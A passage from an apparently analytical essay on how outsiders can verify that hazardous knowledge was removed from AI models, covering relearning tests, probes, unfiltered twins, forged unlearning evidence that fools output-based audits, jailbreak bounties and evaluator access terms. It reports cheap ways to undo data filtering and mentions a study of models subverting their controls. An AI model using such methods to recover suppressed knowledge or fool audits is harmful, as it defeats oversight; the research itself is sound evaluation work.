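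The testers also tried something the certifier had not. This mattered most for Volkswagen, whose defeat device worked only because regulators had published the exact test in advance. The EPA announced in September 2015 that it would start screening for defeat devices, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and both it and CARB now keep the details of their extra road tests secret. This secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Carder and colleagues suggest surprise test cycles, or cycles that change periodically. A regulator could publish each cycle after using it, so that others could check the result without helping a manufacturer prepare for the next one.

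Each tester needed something to compare the results with. The West Virginia team had the legal limit, the Volkswagens' own laboratory scores and the BMW. Road measurements alone would have shown how much the cars polluted, but not that they behaved differently in the laboratory. Roche began with a programmable smart card that contained a similar Infineon chip and gave him far more control than a finished YubiKey would have. Testers of an AI model can compare it with an unfiltered twin, like the one Anthropic trained.

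Finally, other people could check the findings. CARB did so for Volkswagen, and ICCT (2014) soon combined the American results with European data, covering a total of 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars* (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder) reports the university's later laboratory and road tests of five Fiat Chrysler diesels. Replication is particularly important when a small tester accuses a large company. Volkswagen could question one team's instruments, but that defence became much weaker once a regulator had the same result.

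### Money and luck

Both discoveries could easily have been missed. The West Virginia team had proposed a budget of about $194,000, including several options, and the ICCT awarded it $69,387. The team first planned to test near its own campus and in northern Florida, but moved the tests to southern California because it could find suitable cars there. Because of that move, CARB's laboratory took part and provided the official test results. Thiruvengadam says that "serendipity" played a major role.

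Roche's laboratory put its project aside for about a year, resumed it, then abandoned it in the summer of 2023 after disappointing results. Work started again in early 2024. If it hadn't, Infineon's chips might well have passed their next few evaluations too. Nobody knows how many similar projects ended for good shortly before they would have found a flaw.

The rewards for this work are also small compared with its value. The university's centre gained publicity, and some of its researchers' careers benefited, but it received nothing from Volkswagen's settlements. One ten-thousandth of the criminal penalty, $280,000, would have paid for about four such studies. Dinesh Thakur received $48.6 million for exposing Ranbaxy, but whistleblower reward laws do little for a laboratory that is paid to take measurements and publishes them. Regulators could correct this by setting aside a small part of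 their penalties for independent testing.

A successful test can also make a defect sound more dangerous than it is. To copy a YubiKey, an attacker must get hold of it, open it and measure it with specialist equipment. Roche's basic setup cost about €10,000. For some of the work he also used an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000, though he thinks a cheaper one would have been enough. If the victim uses the key together with a password, the attacker needs the password too. Owners can't update the software on older YubiKeys, but Roche advises them to keep using the devices because they still protect against fake login pages, a far more common threat.

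The certificates for these chips were therefore wrong about an important property, but most users were in little danger. How much a wrong certificate matters depends on what an attacker needs to exploit the defect. Someone seeking hazardous knowledge that remains in an open-weight AI model would not have to steal anything or open a device.

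## Experiments on AI models whose hazardous knowledge was removed

Researchers have tested many open-weight models for knowledge that filtering or unlearning was supposed to remove. They use four main kinds of test, and each can fail in a different way.

The simplest test is to ask the model questions about the hazardous subject. A score well above guessing shows that it has some of the knowledge. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may be refusing to answer, or may have knowledge that it fails to use in that format. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, used a specially optimised prompt to draw out the knowledge of hazardous biology left in a model after unlearning. The model scored 53.9% when it only had to pick a letter, but 26.3% on the same questions when it had to write out the answer. A tester who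 used only written answers could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

In the second test, the tester fits a probe to the model's internal activity on some examples and checks it on others. The probe can miss knowledge that is in the weights but doesn't appear in that activity. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that probes find little in models treated with one popular unlearning method, although people can still get the knowledge out of those models with the right prompts.

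The third is the relearning test. Its main difficulty is telling knowledge that returned from knowledge that the retraining supplied.

The fourth compares the model with a twin. For an unlearned model, the most useful twin is one trained from scratch without the hazardous material, because it shows how a model that never learned the material behaves. For a filtered model, the most useful twin is one trained on everything, like the one Anthropic built. However, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that agreement on a finite set of prompts can't establish that unlearning was exact. The larger problem is the computing power needed to retrain a model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes comparison with a retrained model as the gold standard, but infeasible for modern language models for this reason.

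### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test that avoids teaching the model the answers. They chose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If its score on the remaining fifth rises sharply, the most likely explanation is that those facts were still in the weights and that retraining undid whatever was suppressing the whole group.

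Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 65% of the questions correctly before unlearning and 30% afterwards. After retraining on the other facts, it answers 61% of the untouched ones. The share of the lost score that came back is

recovery = (61 − 30) ÷ (65 − 30) = 31 ÷ 35 ≈ 89%

This figure means little without a control, because retraining might have taught the model the style of the questions or some pattern in the right answers. The tester therefore gives the same retraining to a model that was never taught any of the facts. If this control reaches 33%, retraining alone can't explain a score of 61%. With the 157 questions that Deeb and Roger used for each test, the 28-point gap is about five standard errors, so chance can't explain it either. But if the control had reached 58%, the same 89% recovery would be almost no evidence of residual knowledge.

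Deeb and Roger used a slightly different measure, dividing the retrained model's score by the original model's score after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the result was at least 88% for every unlearning method they tried that had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. Guessing raises this ratio. If the original model scored 65%, a model that guessed at random would still "recover" 38% of that score. In the invented example, a ratio of 88% would correspond to a recovery of about 78% by the formula above, so most of the knowledge was still there by either measure.

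Two further experiments support this interpretation. Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays for imaginary people and retrained a model that had never seen them on some of the birthdays. It scored only 31.2% on the rest, so the retraining taught it very little about them. They also built a model that hid birthdays it still held in its weights. Retraining raised its score from 35% to 83%, so the test could detect knowledge that was known to be present.

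The test doesn't always recover facts. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods kept the ratio below 35%. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Researchers who evaluate unlearning by teaching a model made-up facts and then removing them may therefore overestimate how well a method removes hazardous knowledge, which models usually learn during pretraining.

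A low recovery is much weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The design also requires separate facts, but much hazardous knowledge is closer to a skill. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, which is hard to divide into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others.

Other experiments from 2024 had similar results. Feng and colleagues describe one in which a model's score on hazardous biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning. Brief retraining on a few examples of material the model was supposed to keep raised the score to 62.4%, recovering 94% of the loss. These figures come from an earlier generation of unlearning methods and don't measure current ones, but they explain why researchers stopped trusting a low score on its own.

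### When the test supplies the answer

Researchers then found that some of their recovery tests could also mislead them in the other direction, by indicating knowledge that a model did not have. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on questions about some invented authors, and its score on questions about other invented authors rose significantly. The model was older than the dataset, so it could not have had this knowledge to recover. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped it guess. This is the control in the worked example, and here it failed. A tester who had skipped it might have concluded that an unlearned model still remembered the authors.

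Prompts can supply answers too. Some testers use a computer to search for a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculated how much information such a string could carry. Identifying the right answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so getting 55% of 1,300 questions right takes about 1,430 bits. The string in the study they examined could hold roughly 1,500 bits, which is enough to contain those answers, though this doesn't prove that it did.

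A prompt can raise a model's test score without releasing suppressed knowledge. Researchers showed this by optimising a prompt on a copy of a model that had memorised the test. When they added the prompt to questions for the ordinary version of the model, which had not undergone unlearning, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

Soft token attacks produced the clearest false alarms. A language model converts each fragment of text into a list of numbers before processing it. In a soft token attack, the tester adjusts these numbers directly until the model produces a chosen answer. Other researchers had used these attacks to argue that models still held hazardous knowledge after unlearning.

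*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested soft token attacks on models that had learned about a set of invented writers, models that had then gone through one of seven unlearning methods, and models that had never encountered the writers. The attacks worked on all of them, with no statistically significant difference in difficulty. They could also make a model produce strings of more than 400 random characters, which could hardly have been in its training data.

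The attack works on every model because the tester has to know the answer in advance and keeps adjusting the input until the model gives it. A positive result therefore isn't evidence that a particular model kept the knowledge. An auditor who relied on this test would accuse even developers that had removed it.

Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information their method could put into the model and report results in several answer formats. A control model that was never taught the hazardous knowledge is a more direct safeguard, where one is available. Running the same test on it shows how far the score can rise without residual knowledge, even if the tester doesn't understand why it rises.

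### Unlearning methods in 2026

Newer methods can make a model much less willing to give hazardous answers without removing much of what it knows. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) describes a method meant to preserve legitimate scientific knowledge. The method identifies the directions of internal activity that the model uses for harmless technical questions and changes only other directions. After this treatment, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, answered 1.5% of hazardous requests, down from 17.9%, and still answered all the matching harmless ones.

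On multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, however, the same model's score fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, where guessing would have given 25%. A tester would have called the method a great success based on the refusals alone, but would have thought it did almost nothing based on the multiple-choice scores alone. Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. It is therefore suppression, even though it changes the weights.

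Results from the other models support this explanation. One of the four, SmolLM3-3B, answered almost every hazardous request before the method was applied, and the method did not teach it to refuse. Granite-4.2-3B's cybersecurity score fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, close to the level of guessing, but its score on a broad exam of general knowledge also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Across all the models, whenever the score on hazardous knowledge dropped substantially, the general knowledge score dropped too.

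Ronchetti also ran a relearning test on Qwen3.5-4B, and its cybersecurity score did not recover. However, the score had dropped by only about one point after unlearning, so there was hardly anything to recover. A relearning test is informative only if unlearning first lowered the score substantially. Otherwise, the score may not recover simply because the knowledge was never removed.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to language models and measured how sensitive the models' predictions were to each weight before and after. Methods with similar forgetting scores could produce very different internal changes. On one 8-billion-weight model, three methods changed this sensitivity on hazardous material by less than 0.1%, while a fourth changed it by about 7%. Ataee and Triantafillou classify such small changes as "no-op",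 meaning that in effect nothing happened. They also warn that a large change doesn't prove that the knowledge has gone, because a method can damage a model extensively and still miss the knowledge it was meant to remove.

A twin makes it possible to say what the inside of the model ought to look like. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, used three versions of a model: the original, an unlearned version, and a twin trained without the target facts. They copied internal activity from the twin into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much this reduced the original's ability to produce a fact. They then did the same with activity from the unlearned version. For each layer, the degree of erasure is

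erasure = damage from the unlearned version's activity ÷ damage from the twin's activity

If the twin's activity lowers the original's score for a fact by 2.0 units and the unlearned version's activity lowers it by only 0.5, the erasure at that layer is 0.25. The layer still holds three quarters of what distinguishes a model that knows the fact from one that doesn't. Lee and colleagues average the erasure over the relevant layers to get a score from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased as thoroughly as in the twin).

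Lee and colleagues compared their score with 19 other measures on 60 small models, half of which had learned about a set of invented authors. Their score would correctly rank a model with the knowledge against one without it 97.1% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a common measure of how closely a model's answers match the original text. But another measure based only on outputs reached 94.7%, so testers don't always need to look inside a model if nobody is trying to deceive them. That measure did much worse when Lee and colleagues checked whether it behaved sensibly after models were retrained.

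This method requires the twin. Training one is easy when the model is small and the subject is a list of invented authors. For a leading model and a subject like virology, developers would have to decide which of billions of documents to leave out, then repeat the most expensive part of development.

### A genome model that never saw the viruses

A filtered model can still have hazardous knowledge, either from documents the filter missed or from what the model worked out from permitted material. The best-known filtered model is Evo 2, a DNA model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Its poor predictions about human viruses looked like evidence that the filter had worked.

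Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether Evo 2 really lacked the hazardous knowledge its developers had tried to remove. In one task, the model had to rank mutations in human viruses by their effect on the virus. The researchers compared its ranking with laboratory measurements using a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Evo 2's own outputs scored only 0.034. A probe fitted to its internal activity, without retraining the model, scored 0.159. That was comparable to the result for ESM 2, a model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

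ESM 2 works with proteins, was trained on different data, and has a different design from Evo 2, so equal scores don't show that filtering had no effect on Evo 2. An unfiltered Evo 2 might have scored much higher.

A probe also learns from the examples used to fit it, so Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to a control, an ordinary language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's correlation was 52.8% higher, which implies that the control's was about 0.10. The control thus reached nearly two thirds of Evo 2's correlation, and only the remaining third is evidence of something Evo 2 had learned about genomes. In a second task, predicting how deadly strains of influenza are in mice, the probe on Evo 2 reached a correlation of 0.46. That was 77% higher than the control's, which must have been about 0.26.

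So Evo 2 probably holds some information about these viruses, but not much. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation in the rankings. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a blog post about the study, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe a correlation of around 0.2 as "far too low for reliable malicious use". They add that the test of deadliness covered only influenza A, so nobody knows whether it would work for other viruses.

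The filter may also have worked as intended. Evo 2 still learned from a vast range of other DNA, and some general patterns in that DNA probably apply to viruses too. If so, a perfect list of excluded genomes would not have prevented the result.

Wei and colleagues also retrained Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. When the test virus was a different species from the same genus, the model soon predicted its sequence about as well as it predicted harmless DNA like that in its original training data. Retraining mostly failed when the test virus came from a different genus. In one virus family, a standard measure of prediction error fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA. In the other family, retraining made no significant difference.

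Success within a genus is poor evidence of residual knowledge by the standards of Deeb and Roger's test, because closely related viruses share much of their genetic sequence, so training on one species partly teaches the model about the others. More distant relatives make a fairer test, and training largely failed to restore knowledge of them. This is some evidence against the idea that Evo 2 holds a large store of suppressed knowledge about whole families of viruses.

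### Filtered models and their unfiltered twins

The Evo 2 study lacked a comparison model that differed only in whether the hazardous data had been removed from its training. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, made this comparison possible by training protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They kept the rest of the training the same.

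Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Going from the smallest size to the largest improved the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations by 0.196, but the filtered model's by only 0.071, about a third as much. On proteins that don't come from viruses, where the researchers wanted to preserve performance, both improved by about 0.23. At the largest size, filtering lowered the average correlation on viral mutations by 0.124.

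That average conceals large differences between virus families. The correlation fell by 0.34 for retroviruses but by only about 0.02 for the family that includes influenza viruses. A developer who reported only the average might give the impression of a general loss of ability, when most of the loss was in one family.

Maiwald and colleagues also used probes to test whether the models' internal activity revealed which parts of a folded protein touch each other. For viral proteins, the probe on the largest filtered model was 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the one on its unfiltered twin. Filtering had therefore changed the model's internal representations as well as its output, though not by much. The Evo 2 researchers could not have made this measurement because they had no unfiltered twin for comparison.

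Undoing the filtering by retraining the largest model on the missing proteins cost about $80. By the same conversion, the next size down would have cost about $15. The cost rises with model size but remains trivial for anyone with the necessary skills and data.

Maiwald and colleagues retrained the filtered models on the same material that the filter had removed. A model that had never held any of that knowledge would also be expected to learn from this material, so the result doesn't establish that the filtered models had kept it. The experiment shows that filtering is not durable, but measuring how much knowledge remained would require retraining on facts unrelated to those in the test. This matters for certification because a model could lack the knowledge on the day of release even though people who download it could easily add the knowledge by retraining.

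The strongest case for filtering comes from language models. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* compared models with 6.9 billion weights trained on filtered and unfiltered text. Its stronger filter removed 8–10% of the documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions without a list of options, and they showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

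A second experiment gives better evidence about residual knowledge. The researchers retrained the filtered models on text unrelated to biology, which could not have taught them the answers, and their scores on hazardous biology didn't change. They did the same with models protected by circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. This protection quickly failed, and the knowledge became available again. The two kinds of model could look similar when asked questions, but the circuit-breaking models had evidently suppressed their knowledge, while the filtered models appear never to have acquired much of it.

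*Deep Ignorance* and the protein study reach different conclusions, but both suggest that undoing filtering takes little computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. EleutherAI's team agrees that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms. They expect the data to be the main obstacle, and note that the hazardous-knowledge datasets and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to create. Filtering is therefore hardest to undo where the missing material is scarce, and it offers little protection against someone who already has that material.

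A model can also use hazardous knowledge supplied in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the researchers included a relevant passage with each question. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together. All of this work used fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and the models were small by current standards, so it can't show exactly how filtering would perform on a leading model.

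There is some evidence that filtering individual words and word fragments out of training data works better than filtering out whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. They recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up some French from short phrases in English documents, which a filter that judges whole documents could easily overlook. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model could match the word-filtered one on medical text with about one 7,000th of the computing. It needed about one 30th to match a model trained with whole documents filtered out. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, and word-level filtering was ten times as robust to retraining as a leading unlearning method.

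If that trend continues, small twins will be a limited substitute for large ones that are too expensive to train. A developer could train two models at a hundredth of the size, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and publish the difference between them. This would be far more informative than only stating that the data was filtered. But the difference might understate the filter's effect on the full-sized model, and it would not show whether that model had inferred more of the missing knowledge from the remaining data than the small one did.

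### Forged evidence of unlearning

Nobody was trying to cheat in the experiments so far. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (November 2026), Zhou, Zhu and Liu tested what happens when a developer wants to pass an audit without doing the unlearning. They used image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories. They considered requests to forget a whole category, such as a particular person's face, and requests to forget individual pictures.

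To fake the removal of a whole category of images, their fake developer altered only the model's final stage, which turns its internal description of a picture into an answer. The model's internal processing of the images stayed the same. To fake the removal of individual pictures, the developer left the model unchanged and used software that recognised those pictures and returned answers typical of pictures the model had never seen. Checks based on the model's outputs accepted these forgeries about 97% of the time.

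The second forgery is a defeat device like Volkswagen's, and it may be easier to build because a developer given a list of items to forget knows in advance which questions an auditor is likely to ask. Volkswagen's software had to detect that a test was under way.

Zhou and colleagues then designed a check on the model's internal activity. It compares the original model with the supposedly unlearned one and looks for changes that are larger for the pictures it was supposed to forget than for similar pictures it was allowed to keep. The kept pictures provide a baseline, because any update to a model shifts its activity a little. The check accepts a claim of unlearning only if at least two of four measures support it. These measures include how far each picture's internal description has moved and whether its nearest neighbours are still the same. The check rejected 99.5% of the forgeries in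 one setting and 99.8% in the other. Its overall accuracy was 98.9% and 94.9% respectively, so it also misjudged some honest cases.

These rates can't be applied to language models. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories, and the auditor knows exactly which pictures it should have forgotten, whereas nobody can list every sentence that contributes to a language model's knowledge of virology. The forgeries were also designed to fool checks on outputs. A developer that knew about the internal check might alter the model's activity just enough to pass, although Zhou and colleagues argue that this would be much harder and more expensive.

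The check also tests for change rather than removal, so a method might pass it by scrambling the model's activity for hazardous subjects while leaving the facts recoverable. An auditor would still need a relearning test with a never-taught control to find out whether the knowledge could come back.

The check works only if the auditor has the original model and can trust the system that reports the internal activity. Zhou and colleagues assume both. Someone testing an open-weight model can run it on their own computer, but may not have the version from before unlearning. With a closed model, the developer would have to supply both versions and the readings of their internal activity, and a developer willing to forge a model's answers could try to forge these too.

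## Who can test a closed AI model, and on what terms

An outsider can run only those tests on a closed model that its developer makes possible. Each level of access permits different ones.

| What the tester has | Ask questions | Relearning test | Probe | Compare with a twin | Check the data filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
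| Readings of internal activity | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Full weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Full weights of the model and of an unfiltered twin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training records alone | No | No | No | No | Yes |

With a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them without releasing the weights. The developer can screen the examples and would probably reject any about pathogens. A tester could still retrain the model on harmless text, which was enough to undo the circuit-breaking protection in EleutherAI's experiments. If the model's score on hazardous questions then rose well above a control's, that would be good evidence that hazardous knowledge remained. The tester would learn little from a score that didn't rise, because a filter might be blocking the answers or stronger retraining might have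 raised it.

Training records include the documents that passed a filter and the logs of the developer's own tests. They are the only way to estimate how much hazardous material got through, but they don't show how much of it the model learned.

### Why anyone could examine Evo 2

Wei and colleagues needed no permission to test Evo 2, because its developers had put the weights online. They used a version with 7 billion weights. One retraining run took about 29 hours of computing on a chip that anyone can rent for a few dollars an hour, and it raised the model's correlation on viral mutations from 0.034 to 0.164. The developers could not have stopped the work or insisted on reading the paper first.

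An academic who wanted to do the same with Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra could not download the model. She could ask it questions, but OpenAI's terms of use forbid bypassing its safety measures, so she might lose her account even for that.

Withholding the weights also protects the public, because an attacker with Evo 2's weights can do everything Wei and colleagues did. Hazardous knowledge left in a closed model is dangerous mainly if somebody steals the weights or the other safeguards fail.

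Those safeguards can fail. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging of suspicious conversations. Anthropic later used one of its models to search the transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing.

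A tester with an ordinary customer account could not have found this lapse, because the filters were missing only on the contractors' route. On that route, any knowledge of biological weapons in the model had one less layer of protection than Anthropic intended.

### Assessors inside Anthropic

Some outsiders now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave desks, company equipment and internal tools to six METR employees, whose access is similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them.

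Earlier terms were much worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under an older agreement. They saw only the internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, though it redacted nothing.

Redaction can still remove most of the evidence a reader would want to check. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. A British House of Commons committee then asked for the redacted material. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's office for the UK and Ireland, refused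 in a letter dated 4 December but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

That assessment was about the speed of AI research. A developer would have two reasons to redact a report on residual knowledge, since details of a data filter are commercially valuable and details of what it missed could be dangerous. Readers would have to take the assessor's word for the result, so the assessor's independence would matter a great deal.

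Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Ending an arrangement it had announced so publicly would embarrass Anthropic, but that constrains the company less than a law would.

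Payment raises a similar problem. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they evaluate. Yet according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), the company pays the consulting firm Accenture to assess it, and said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is right about that, judging by the auditors who exposed fraud and lost the client. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including funding.

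Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which has far more relevant expertise than most evaluators for testing biological knowledge. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their subject as alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

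Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

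Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

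Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four choices but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz also quotes a term of Apollo Research's agreement that lets it publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. So if an engineer told an assessor that a data filter had failed, OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it, unless the assessor found other proof, though Apollo Research could disclose that OpenAI had declined.

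None of the announced assessments at either company appears to cover knowledge the developer says it removed. The closest existing work measures what a model can do. For example, outside teams assessed whether GPT-5 could plan laboratory work, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Such a test could contradict a claim of removal if the model scored high, but it could not confirm the claim.

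The access itself would often be good enough. If their work requires it, OpenAI's assessors can receive training data, source code and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). A biologist could then read a sample of the data that the filter let through, or compare a model before and after unlearning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses risks that arise earlier in development. The final version matters most for residual knowledge, but an assessor may need an earlier version to interpret it.

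Publishing the results would be harder. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unfiltered twin would almost always be such a model, since the developer built the filtered model to avoid releasing the unfiltered one. Under the same terms, an assessor could run the most informative comparison available, between the two models, but could not publish it.

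### Government testers and required audits

Governments can keep secrets that a university can't, and they have no share price to protect. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test leading models under voluntary agreements with developers. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed both institutes, which were then called AI Safety Institutes or were just changing that name, among the outside testers it had worked with. It also said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates.

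The British institute also has the right skills. Some of its researchers worked on the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, and in 2025 it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. But neither institute seems to have published a test of whether a closed model's data filter worked, and apparently neither can compel a developer to hand over weights or build a twin.

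An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. How much these audits could reveal about residual knowledge will depend on what auditors must examine. If they only check whether a developer follows its own published rules, they could notice a missing relearning test only if the developer had promised to run one. TÜV Rheinland's eight visits to PIP's factory were much the same kind of process audit.

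### Bounties for biological-safety flaws

Developers also pay outsiders to find flaws and report them privately. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5, meaning a single prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical questions it should have refused. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts could earn $10,000. OpenAI invited some testers and vetted applications from others. Everyone had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and any findings. Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty the same year, with rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of its filters.

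Secrecy makes sense here, because a prompt that defeats a filter will work for an attacker until the developer repairs it. The incentives are weak, however. Suppose 50 equally skilled teams compete for a single prize of $25,000, and there is a 40% chance that any of them succeeds. Each team can expect to earn

0.4 × $25,000 ÷ 50 = $200

for what may be weeks of work, and the 49 or 50 teams that win nothing can't publish what they learned either. A researcher who tests an open-weight model earns no prize but can publish a result of any kind, including a failure to recover anything. For an academic, a publication may easily be worth more than $200.

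A jailbreak bounty is also poorly suited to finding hazardous knowledge left in a model, because it rewards getting past the filters, and a team whose prompts all fail can't tell whether the filters blocked them or the model lacked the knowledge. A bounty for leftover knowledge would have to give testers a way around the filters, preferably by letting them submit a retraining experiment for the developer or a government institute to run. It could pay a fixed fee for any sound experiment, whatever the result, so that the developer would also receive negative results, and it could let testers publish the scores.

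### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who test a closed model without an invitation may lose their accounts or be sued. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies adopt a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Hundreds of researchers and others signed a letter supporting it.

American law only partly protects people who test AI models without the company's permission. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal computer-crime law over good-faith security research. That policy does not bind AI companies, which can still sue researchers or close their accounts. It is also unclear whether testing a model for virology knowledge counts as security research.

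The best argument for protecting outside testers comes from Volkswagen's cars and Infineon's chips. If the two companies could have forbidden outside tests in their terms of sale, both defects would probably have stayed hidden longer. An AI developer that can close a critic's account can block at least the simplest test of its model.

Developers point out that an honest tester's conversation about pathogens looks exactly like an attacker's, and that anyone can claim good faith. They also worry about competitors, with some reason, since Anthropic found thousands of fraudulent accounts being used to copy Claude's abilities. These are good reasons to refuse protection to anonymous users, but much weaker reasons to refuse it to a named virologist whose university has approved the experiment and who has told the developer which account she will use. A safe harbour for registered testers would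 let the developer watch the work without being able to stop it.

Even a generous safe harbour would only protect people who use the access they already have. It would cover asking the model questions (the top row of the table) and perhaps using a fine-tuning service. For a probe or a full relearning test on a closed model, a law would have to require the developer to provide access, much as California requires emissions tests before approving a car.

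### When publishing the proof spreads the hazard

Software researchers usually warn the maker before they publish a flaw, which MedSec did not do with St. Jude. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the publication deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and publishing after the repair is released does little harm to anyone who has installed it.

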